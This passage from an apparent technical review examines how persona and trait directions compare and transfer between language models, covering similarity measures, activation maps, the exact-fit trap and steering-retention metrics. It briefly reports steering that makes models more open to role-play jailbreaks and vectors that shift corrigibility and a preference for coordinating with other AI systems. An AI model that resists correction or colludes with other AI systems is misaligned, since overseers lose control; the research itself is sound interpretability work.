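| Llama | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

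Only "generous" appears in two of the three lists of nearest traits, and no trait appears in all three. The researchers describe Gemma's Assistant as emotionally regulated, Qwen's as thoughtful and Llama's as socially intelligent. However, small differences in cosine can change which five of the 240 traits rank highest, so the lists exaggerate the disagreement.

To test whether the arrangement existed before post-training, the researchers ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's responses through its base model. The first three principal components had direct cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts, and each role's two vectors had a cosine above 0.99. The component cosines are more informative because PCA subtracts the mean. A role vector is an average activation, so a large activation common to all text could push its cosine towards 1. Because the instruction-tuned model wrote all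 the text, the test shows only that the base model represents these characters in much the same way when processing it.

Steering along the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average role to the default Assistant, had partly similar effects in the three models. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks in all three, and steering away made them more likely to adopt another identity. But these identities were mostly human in Qwen, mostly nonhuman in Gemma, and evenly split in Llama. Models with closely matching role loadings can therefore still behave differently when steered.

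### The Big Five in four models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared fewer traits in more models. They extracted directions for the Big Five traits from 200 pairs of contrasting examples per trait, then averaged the cosines between traits over a range of layers in each model:

| Pair of traits | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
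| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Openness, extraversion | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Openness, agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Openness, neuroticism | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
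| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.29 |

The correlations between these columns range from 0.898 for Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B to 0.986 for the two Qwen models. Li and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every pair, but their test treats the ten cosines as independent. A relabelling test on five traits cannot give a p-value below 0.008.

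Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between neuroticism and the other traits. Cosines involving neuroticism are nearly all negative, and the rest are all positive. Psychologists could also describe the same dimension by its other end, emotional stability. Using that end instead reverses the vector in every model and changes the sign of four cosines, but does not change the geometry. The six correlations then range from 0.49 (Llama and Qwen3.5-9B, down from 0.93) to 0.90.

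One solution is to take the cosine between the two columns without subtracting the mean. Reversing a trait in both models then does not change the score, because each affected product keeps its sign. By this measure, the six pairs score between 0.90 and 0.96. The models therefore agree on the main pattern, but five traits are too few to show agreement on much else.

### Comparison with human ratings

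With hundreds of traits, a relabelling test has far more power. Geng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human judgement using 385 trait scales and 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers on an online quiz. They counted two traits as close if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. For example, people who find a character kind usually also find the character forgiving.

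The model's table and the human table correlated at 0.765 over 73,920 pairs of traits. In 10,000 relabellings, the correlation averaged almost exactly 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and never reached 0.765. Near-synonyms explain little of the match, since the correlation was still 0.708 after the researchers removed pairs within groups of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable.

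They also measured agreement for each trait separately by correlating its row in the two tables. The median correlation was 0.80. Scales with clear behavioural signs, such as empath–psychopath, matched best. The worst matches included scales such as Coke–Pepsi, for which even human ratings carry little information.

PCA on the model's trait vectors gave a first component related to intellectual competence and a second related to warmth, which together explained 59% of the variance. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in human impressions of personality in the 1960s.

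A human reference could help compare many models, because each model needs only one comparison with the same table. But Geng and colleagues tested a single model, and two models that both agree with people may not agree with each other. If both correlated with the human table at 0.765, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1. The models still need to be compared directly, and even a strong match could reflect similar text rather than similar internal representations, as a later section discusses.

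### If persona space is curved

All these methods measure similarity with straight lines and angles. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that this misrepresents how personas are arranged, because personas lie on a curved surface in activation space. If so, the straight line between two personas can pass through a region that corresponds to no persona, just as a straight line between London and Sydney passes through the Earth's interior.

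They extracted vectors for about 2,000 personas in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and estimated that the vectors lie on a surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. To measure distance along this surface, they connected each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links. A step counted as longer if it went in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ.

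The distances were tested on 10,000 sets of three personas. In each set, the first persona behaved much more like the second than like the third, so a good distance should place it closer to the second than to the third. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
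| Straight line, rescaled by direction | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest path, no rescaling | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Shortest path, with rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

In Llama, rescaling alone, which requires no curvature, provides 2.2 of the 6.1 points gained over the straight line, and the shortest path adds the other 3.9. Its advantage was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of persona pairs where it deviated most from the straight line, and 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter where it deviated least.

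The objection therefore calls for care with cosines between very different personas, but it does not rule out comparing arrangements. Shortest-path distances also stay the same when a model's activations rotate, so they could replace the cosines in RSA. However, they need many personas to fill in the surface, and five or even 240 trait vectors may be too few. Xu and colleagues found that professional personas formed dense clusters and fictional characters lay in sparser regions in all three models. They did not correlate the models' distance tables, so it is still unknown whether models look more or less alike by shortest-path distance than by cosine.

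## Fitting a map between two activation spaces

Comparing how traits are arranged in two models shows whether the arrangements are similar, but it does not convert a vector from one model's space to the other's. To do that, researchers fit a map from model A's activations to model B's, using pairs of activations recorded on the same texts at matched layers and positions. Applying the map to A's sycophancy vector gives a direction in B's space, which researchers can compare with B's own sycophancy vector or use to steer B. How strongly a successful result supports the claim that the models represent sycophancy similarly depends on the kind of map and the texts used to fit it.

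### Four kinds of map

Least squares finds the matrix M with the smallest squared prediction error over all the texts:

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A‖²

An affine map, h_B ≈ M h_A + b, includes a constant offset b because the two models' activations usually centre on different points. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of M, which makes the map less sensitive to peculiarities of the texts used to fit it. Researchers choose λ by checking predictions on texts left out of the fit.

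The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. After subtracting each model's mean activation, it computes the singular value decomposition Σ h_B h_Aᵀ = U S Vᵀ and uses Q = U Vᵀ as the map, leaving out S so that the map does no stretching.

The more a map can change, the less its success shows about the models:

| Map | What it can change | What success on new traits would imply |
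|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Coordinates only | The models arrange these traits with the same angles |
| Linear or affine | Also lengths and angles | The trait directions correspond, but their arrangement may differ |
| Nonlinear network | Almost anything, given enough data | A's activations contain the information needed to predict B's |

If a rotation fails to map one model's activation space onto another's, a more general linear map may still relate them. The failure of a well-fitted linear map is therefore stronger evidence that the models differ than the failure of a rotation.

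Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared a rotation with ridge regression on language models from five families. For each of thousands of words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted both maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no stem with the first set. The rotation achieved 92% of the ridge map's steering effect. A rotation therefore seems to capture most of the correspondence between these word directions, though 6,000 examples may be too few to fit the best linear map. The study did not test persona traits.

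Sadeghi and Becker compared a rotation with ridge regression for transferring truthfulness and sentiment probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The rotation did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases. It did clearly worse in the other two, both transfers of sentiment probes into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, while ridge regression kept 86% and 91%.

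### Different tokenisers and widths

If two models share a tokeniser, every token gives a pair of activations. If they don't, the tokens may not line up. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) call this a major obstacle to transfer between families. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by cutting texts at word boundaries and using only the last token, which then ends the same word in every model. Murphy and Brostow kept only words that are a single token in all five of their tokenisers, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words.

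Different widths are less of a problem because M can be rectangular. A Procrustes map can also fit the narrower space inside the wider one without distortion, or drop some directions when mapping the other way. But no linear map from a narrower model can cover all of a wider model's space. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a linear map from the smaller model to the larger misses at least 1,280 dimensions, along with any part of a persona vector that lies in them.

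Least squares gives exactly one best M if the fitting activations span the whole source space. Bello and colleagues also warn that the map may not be unique when the source is narrower than the target, but the target's width does not affect uniqueness in a least-squares fit.

### Why steering vectors and probes need different rules

Let M and b map A's activations to B's, and let N and c define a separately fitted reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c.

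Steering adds a vector v to A's activation. The corresponding change in B is

(M(h_A + v) + b) − (M h_A + b) = M v

A steering vector therefore goes through the forward map, and the offset b cancels. Bello and colleagues nevertheless add b to their transferred vectors, which makes the vectors for different traits more alike because b is the same for every trait.

A probe w computes a score, w·h_A. In B, only h_B is available, so we have to estimate h_A with the reverse map:

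w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe in B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally, so it does not affect their ranking.

For example, suppose B doubles A's first coordinate, so (x, y) becomes (2x, y). A steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1), but a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Two texts with activations (3, 0) and (0, 4) in A have probe scores of 3 and 4. In B their activations are (6, 0) and (0, 4), and the correct probe again gives 3 and 4. If we transferred the probe with the forward map, it would become (2, 1) and the scores would be 12 and 4, which reverses the ranking.

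With a Procrustes map, the reverse map is the transpose of the forward map, even between models of different widths. A persona vector used for both steering and monitoring in model A therefore becomes the same vector in model B for both uses. With least-squares or ridge maps fitted separately in each direction, it generally becomes two different vectors, one for steering and one for monitoring.

Sadeghi and Becker measured what happens with the wrong rule. The effect was most extreme for Gemma, shown here as a share of what the target model's own direction achieves (for probes, above chance):

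| Transfer | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes from Llama and Qwen into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Steering vectors from Gemma into Llama and Qwen | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

A researcher who used the wrong rule could easily conclude that Gemma represents these concepts differently from the other two models.

### How least squares can match unrelated models

If researchers fit a map on too few texts, and compute a persona vector from those same texts, the map can transfer the vector perfectly even between models that have nothing in common.

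Suppose there are n texts with activations a₁, …, aₙ in model A and b₁, …, bₙ in model B. If n is no larger than A's width and A's activations are linearly independent, then:

1. Some matrix M sends each aᵢ exactly to bᵢ, whatever the bᵢ are. This is a basic fact of linear algebra, since a linear map can take any values on independent vectors.
2. Least squares finds such a matrix, because its error is zero.
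3. The persona vector in A is the mean of the aᵢ for texts with the trait minus the mean for texts without it. M is linear, so it sends this vector to the same difference of means computed from the bᵢ.
4. That difference is B's own persona vector.

The cosine is therefore 1, and steering with the transferred vector has exactly the same effect as steering with B's own.

Two texts in three dimensions are enough to show this. The activations in B are arbitrary numbers:

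| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic text | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 5, −1) |
| Neutral text | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 3) |
| Persona vector | (1, −1, 0) | (−2, 5, −4) |

The map sends (x, y, z) to x·(2, 5, −1) + y·(4, 0, 3). It sends A's persona vector to (2, 5, −1) − (4, 0, 3) = (−2, 5, −4), which is B's persona vector. But the map's output doesn't depend on A's third dimension, so if A's politeness vector is (0, 0, 1), the map sends it to zero, whatever B's politeness vector is.

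Replacing A's activations with random numbers is a better control than shuffling which activations are paired, because the match stays perfect and this exposes the problem. Shuffling hides it. The shuffled map would send A's vector to a difference between random groups of B's activations, which would not match B's persona vector, so the real map would look good by comparison.

Having slightly more texts than dimensions reduces the problem but does not remove it. For unrelated models, least squares explains about d/n of the variance on the fitting texts, where d is A's width and n is the number of texts. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 texts, that is still about half. Rotations have the same problem when there are few texts. A few random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can line them up with almost any other such set. Ordinary CKA approaches 1 with few items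 for the same reason.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, fitted their main maps on the same texts they used to compute the concept vectors, with at most 1,000 pairs per concept for models more than 3,500 dimensions wide. Reusing the texts with fewer pairs than dimensions could by itself explain why the transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. The next section covers their tests of maps fitted on other concepts' texts.

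### Fitting on neutral text

The remedy is to fit the map on many texts unrelated to the trait, then test it on traits not used in the fit. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, about three for each dimension of the models' activations. If a truthfulness vector still works after the transfer, the map cannot simply have memorised it.

A disadvantage of fitting the map on neutral text is that such text may contain little of the trait. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 23% to 47% on the sentiment texts and 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts. If a transfer fails, the map may therefore be the cause.

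Ridge regression can distort a persona vector even when the two models are identical. The fitted map multiplies the vector's component along each direction of variation by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squares of the centred activations along that direction and λ is the ridge penalty. Suppose a persona vector is (1, 1), with s = 100 along the first direction, s = 1 along the second, and λ = 9. The map turns it into about (0.92, 0.10). Its cosine with the correct vector is only 0.78, because the map nearly removes the component along the direction in which activations vary little across the fitting texts.

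A compromise is to fit the map on responses that show many other traits, and to hold out the tested trait and its near-synonyms. The fitting texts then resemble the test texts but don't include examples of the tested trait.

### The stitching study

Chen and colleagues tested affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in three families. They call the maps stitches, because computation can start in one model and finish in the other. They fitted the maps on 180,000 web texts, and the two models in each pair shared a tokeniser.

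They trained a map up to the larger model and a map down to the smaller one together. For activations a in the smaller model and b in the larger one, the loss was

‖Up(a) − b‖² + ‖Down(b) − a‖² + α‖Down(Up(a)) − a‖² + α‖Up(Down(b)) − b‖²

with each term averaged over coordinates. The first two terms reward accurate predictions, and the last two reward maps that undo each other. They set α to 1.

To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and let the other model's later layers predict the next token. Lower losses are better:

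| | Pythia 70m and 160m | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Starts in smaller, ends in larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Starts in larger, ends in smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Smaller, mapped up and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger, mapped down and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

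Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched one. This fits GPT-2, where starting in the small model and ending in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. But it cannot be the whole explanation for Pythia and Gemma, where the stitched models do worse than either model alone. In Gemma, starting in the 2B model and ending in the larger one raises the loss by 0.76 compared with the 2B model alone, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token.

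The low losses after mapping up and back are weaker evidence of similarity than they may appear. Almost any map into a larger space can be undone, even if its output doesn't correspond to anything the larger model represents.

They also transferred sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The transferred SAE maps the larger model's activation down, applies the smaller model's SAE, and maps the result back up. Without further training, this left much more of the variance unexplained than the original SAE did in its own model:

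| Pair | Original SAE | Transferred SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Single directions transferred better in Pythia, where probes trained on the 70m model's activations were about as accurate on the 160m model as the 160m model's own probes, averaged over eight datasets.

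The steering test used Gemma models and a direction for each of 20 European languages. Each direction was the difference between mean activations on text in that language and on English text. The researchers steered the models on 163 prompts that did not ask for the language and counted how many responses used it. Without steering, at most 1% did.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
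|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web texts used to fit the map. The Greek results suggest that the map causes at least part of the poor transfer, because each model has a Greek vector that works in that model, but the 2B model's vector hardly works when mapped into the 9B model. If so, a trait that rarely appears in the web texts, as extreme cruelty might, could also transfer badly between models that represent it similarly.

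A transferred vector can work better than the target model's own vector. The 9B model's own vector produced French in only 9% of responses, compared with 69% for the transferred vector, and Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same pattern. Such a result may mean only that the target's own vector was poor.

Transfer was weaker when Chen and colleagues tried vectors for following formatting instructions in the chat versions of Gemma. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which come just before the position where they took the vectors and do not occur in the web texts used to fit the map. Persona vectors also come from chat models, so the texts used to fit a map for them should include conversations in each model's chat format.

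## Testing whether a transferred steering vector works

After an activation map converts model A's politeness vector into a direction in model B, the most direct test is to steer B with that direction. If B becomes more polite, the map has carried over something that affects politeness. How much this shows about the two models depends on how the effect compares in size with that of B's own politeness vector, and on whether a vector unrelated to politeness would have made B just as polite.

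### Transfer retention

Transfer retention is the share of the own vector's effect that the transferred vector keeps, after subtracting the effect of a random vector:

retention = (S_transferred − S_random)/(S_own − S_random)

Each S is the change in B's trait score compared with no steering. If B's own vector raises politeness by 40 points, a random vector by 5 and the transferred vector by 30, the retention is (30 − 5)/(40 − 5), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as B's own, and 0 means it works no better than a random one.

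The subtraction matters because almost any disturbance increases some behaviours. Sadeghi and Becker put 4,000 trivia questions to Llama, Qwen and Gemma and let them answer "I don't know". Each model's vector was the difference in mean activation between questions it never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. They then steered each model with its own vector, the other models' vectors and a random vector, all matched to have the same side effect on neutral text. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the share of "I don't know" responses on questions where the model had been giving varying wrong answers. Sadeghi and Becker report the ratio without the subtraction, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

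| Source → target | Own | Random | Transferred | Plain ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 30.1 | 9 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 30.1 | 9 | 23.9 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen → Llama | 44.4 | 7 | 13.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemma → Llama | 44.4 | 7 | 14.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Llama → Gemma | 18.3 | 1 | 10.4 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 18.3 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Llama's vector seems to keep 40% of the effect in Qwen, but a random vector would produce most of that. The remaining 3 percentage points amount to about four of the 123 questions.

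Retention is unreliable when the target's own vector has only a slightly larger effect than a random one. If the effects were 6 for the own vector, 5 for the random one and 7 for the transferred one, retention would be (7 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 2. Sadeghi and Becker calculate a steering ratio only if the 95% interval for the own vector's effect excludes zero. For retention, the own vector's effect should clearly exceed the random vector's. A value above 1 may also mean only that the target's own vector was poor, as with the French vector in the stitching study.

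### Controls

A random vector is the easiest control to beat, because B's activations hardly vary along most random directions. A shuffled map, fitted after mispairing the two models' activations, is harder to beat. It removes the correspondence between the models, but the vector it produces still tends to lie along directions in which B's activations vary a lot. Murphy and Brostow include both controls in their tests of rotations. Neither detects the exact-fit trap from the previous section; detecting that requires replacing A's activations with random numbers.

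All the vectors also need to have the same side effect on unrelated text. Otherwise, a vector transferred with a random map can change the result more than one transferred with the fitted map, as happened in a test by Huang and colleagues. They measured the probability that Qwen2-7B gave to the answer favouring coordination with other AI systems. It was 9.4% without steering, 11.4% with the model's own vector, 11.3% with a vector transferred from Llama 2, and 48.8% when they replaced the fitted map with a matrix of random numbers.

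Across the seven two-choice tests, random matrices mostly pushed the answers towards 50%, as if the model were guessing, so their larger effect does not mean they produced a better vector. The effect is probably large because a random matrix whose entries have a variance of 1 makes a vector about 60 times longer at these widths. The retention formula gives 1.00 here, which is meaningless because the random effect is far larger than both of the others.

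### The trait-by-trait table

A transferred politeness vector might make B more polite only because it makes B more agreeable in every way. Testing this requires steering with several transferred vectors and scoring every trait each time. In an invented example:

| Transferred vector | Politeness | Humour | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +30 | 0 | +15 |
| Humour | −3 | +24 | +6 |
| Optimism | +12 | +6 | +27 |

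Each vector changes its own trait the most. If all nine entries were +25, each vector could still have high retention, but the map would have transferred only a general shift.

A transferred vector can affect other traits and still be a good copy. If B's own politeness vector also raises optimism by 15 points, the transferred one should do the same. The table for the transferred vectors therefore needs to be shown next to one for B's own vectors.

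Subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean, then adding back the overall mean, removes general shifts. Here the row means are 15, 9 and 15, the column means are 13, 10 and 16, and the overall mean is 13. The politeness vector's effect on politeness becomes 30 − 15 − 13 + 13 = 15, and its effect on humour becomes 0 − 15 − 10 + 13 = −12. A table of nine equal entries would become all zeros. Murphy and Brostow apply the same correction to words when checking how steering towards one word changes the probability of every other word.

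Huang and colleagues scored each vector only on its own concept, as did Bello and colleagues. The table would be especially useful for Bello and colleagues' method, which adds the same constant to every transferred vector.

### Eleven concepts in three models

Huang and colleagues transferred vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of their eleven concepts, including corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) and a preference for short-term rewards, came with two-choice questions. For these, the vector was a mean difference, and the score was the probability of the answer that showed the tendency. For the other four, including happiness, the vector was the first principal component of the differences between contrasting prompts. A language model rated the happiness of the responses from 0 to 10.

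They first fitted each map on the concept's own texts, then on those of a different concept. The figures below are plain ratios of the transferred vector's effect to the own vector's:

| Source → target | Corrigibility, own texts | Corrigibility, other texts | Happiness, own texts | Happiness, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 0.05 |
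| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The results with the concept's own texts are very weak evidence of transfer, even though they look near-perfect, because of the exact-fit trap. The corrigibility set has 290 items and the happiness set 204, far fewer than the models' 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, so a mapping can fit them exactly. That is why the corrigibility ratios are all within 7% of 1.

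The happiness ratios vary more, which an exact fit would also produce. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the differences between prompts. The map turns the source model's component into a sum of the target's own happiness differences but keeps the source's weights, so the result may differ from the target's principal component.

The results from maps fitted on another concept's texts are evidence of transfer, because the fitting data did not include the concept being steered. For corrigibility, all six vectors worked to some extent. For happiness, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 1.12. Some of this variation may come from the steering strengths, which the researchers chose by hand for happiness, without matching side effects. For example, they multiplied Llama 2's happiness vector by 4.0 in Qwen2 with the first map but by 1.8 with the second.

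Huang and colleagues took even the "other" texts from the same dataset, so the format was similar. That similarity may have helped on two-choice questions, where 38 of the 42 vectors transferred with these maps moved the probability in the intended direction. When a language model rated the target models' written answers for the same seven concepts, only 26 of 42 vectors moved the score in the intended direction.

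Huang and colleagues also found that maps fitted on different concepts were far more similar to one another than to random matrices. Random matrices are a weak baseline here, because the maps had no constant offset. Each map therefore had to send the average activation on two-choice questions in one model to the average in the other, which alone would make the maps similar.

### Transfer between model sizes

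Bello and colleagues avoided the exact-fit problem by fitting their map on ten million tokens of general text. They transferred vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In one example, a transferred vector for mentioning dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated passage with a story about a dog-catcher.

For a broader test, they used multiple-choice questions on 13 traits and beliefs. They measured how much the 9B model preferred one answer to the other when steered with its own vector and when steered with the transferred one. Across questions, the two sets of preferences had a mean correlation of 0.97 for narcissism, 0.88 for openness and 0.73, the lowest, for a preference for short-term rewards.

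These correlations are not retention values, and they could be high even if the transferred vector did nothing. Before any steering, the model already prefers some answers much more strongly than others. If steering changes these preferences only a little, they will correlate strongly whichever vector is used. Steering with a random vector would have shown how much of the correlation was due to the questions alone, but Bello and colleagues did not report this test.

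In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from one model to another without running any text through either. A token's output embedding is the vector whose dot product with the final activation gives the token's score. They used least squares to map the output embeddings of 100,000 tokens in one model to those of the same tokens in the other, then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle of the network.

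This could work because a vector added at an early layer stays in the residual stream and can raise the scores of related tokens at the end. For example, Lee and colleagues transferred a vector for preferring short-term rewards from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model. At layer 14, the tokens nearest to the vector included "simpler" and "immediate". At layer 26, the tokens nearest to its opposite included "waiting".

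One study steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility. In most cases, changing the steering strength had much the same effect as it did with the 8B model's own vector. Vectors transferred between four sizes of GPT-2 also usually reduced toxic text about as much as the receiving model's own vector. These comparisons included unsteered models but not models steered with random vectors.

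The map cannot have memorised the trait, since it used no trait texts and had many more tokens than dimensions. However, it needs the models to share a vocabulary, and all the tests were between models of the same family. Lee and colleagues found that output embeddings were arranged similarly across the GPT-2 models and across the Llama 3 models, but much less so across the Gemma 2 models, on which they did not test steering. Bello and colleagues' results suggest that vectors can still transfer between Gemma 2 models with a map fitted on activations.

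Bello and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who transferred vectors mainly with a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Sadeghi and Becker list this work among transfers both between model sizes and across model families. Oozeer and colleagues trained their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. A flexible map trained this way could reproduce the target model's own vector even if the two models represent the concept differently, so its success is weaker evidence of similarity than the success of a linear map fitted on neutral text.

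### Twelve transfers between three families

Sadeghi and Becker made the most careful comparison across model families. Using their maps fitted on neutral text, they transferred probes and mean-difference vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which gave six source-target pairs for each concept. They compared each transferred steering vector with the target model's own vector at the same level of side effects.

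For probes, they used the AUROC, the reading score described earlier, which is 0.5 by chance:

probe ratio = (AUROC_transferred − 0.5)/(AUROC_own − 0.5)

For steering, they used the plain ratio of effects:

| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
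| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Leaving out a random-vector control probably matters less here than in the trivia test, because steering scores can move in either direction and small random effects should roughly cancel on average.

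Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 cases, but only one case, the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, met the researchers' criteria for shared probing without shared steering. They had decided in advance to count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. Two sentiment transfers, from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, met the criteria for both shared probing and shared steering. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between 0.5 and 0.8.

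The gap between probes and steering is also smaller than it looks, because the AUROC has a ceiling. Assuming that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.97 gives a d′ of about 2.66. If a transferred probe loses a third of this distance, its AUROC falls only to about 0.895, and it still keeps 84% of its above-chance performance. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65% to 79%. They still did better than the steering vectors in all six truthfulness transfers, but in only three of the six for sentiment.

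The maps may account for some of the lost steering effect, since they predicted activations much less well on the concept texts than on neutral ones. They fit the sentiment texts better than the truthfulness texts, and sentiment also had the higher steering ratios. On the truthfulness texts, however, the map from Llama to Gemma explained the most variance (26%) but gave the lowest steering ratio (0.44), while the map from Gemma to Qwen explained the least (13%) and gave the highest (0.69). The variance a map explains is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers a particular direction, probably because most of the variance is unrelated to truthfulness.

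The twelve transfers are also far from independent, because they involve only three models and an oddity in one model affects eight of the results. For example, Gemma's own mean-difference vectors steer it but are poor probes. In both transfers of sentiment into Gemma, the transferred vector kept at least 70% of the effect even though it was nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own sentiment vector. A later section discusses this result.

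The results also depend on the kind of vector transferred. Sadeghi and Becker tried directions partway between the mean difference and the best probe. For sentiment, one of these had a larger effect than the transferred mean difference in all six cases, reaching 79% to 120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. But this direction also steered better than the mean difference within each model, and the transferred version had only 63% to 85% of the effect of the target's own version. Retention should therefore be calculated with the same kind of vector in the numerator and the denominator.

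### Rotating word directions

Murphy and Brostow's rotations of word directions kept 92% of the steering effect of a general linear map and also worked across model families. They computed these directions at the layer they steered, whereas Lee and colleagues assumed that the output embeddings would still be a good guide at earlier layers. In one example, Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also accepts images. Adding it while Qwen3-VL-2B processed a photo of a dog changed the model's answer to "elephant".

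The 92% is the rotation's effect as a share of the linear map's, so it is not a retention value, which compares a transferred vector with the target's own. If the linear map kept half of the effect of the target's own vector, the rotation would keep 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 of it.

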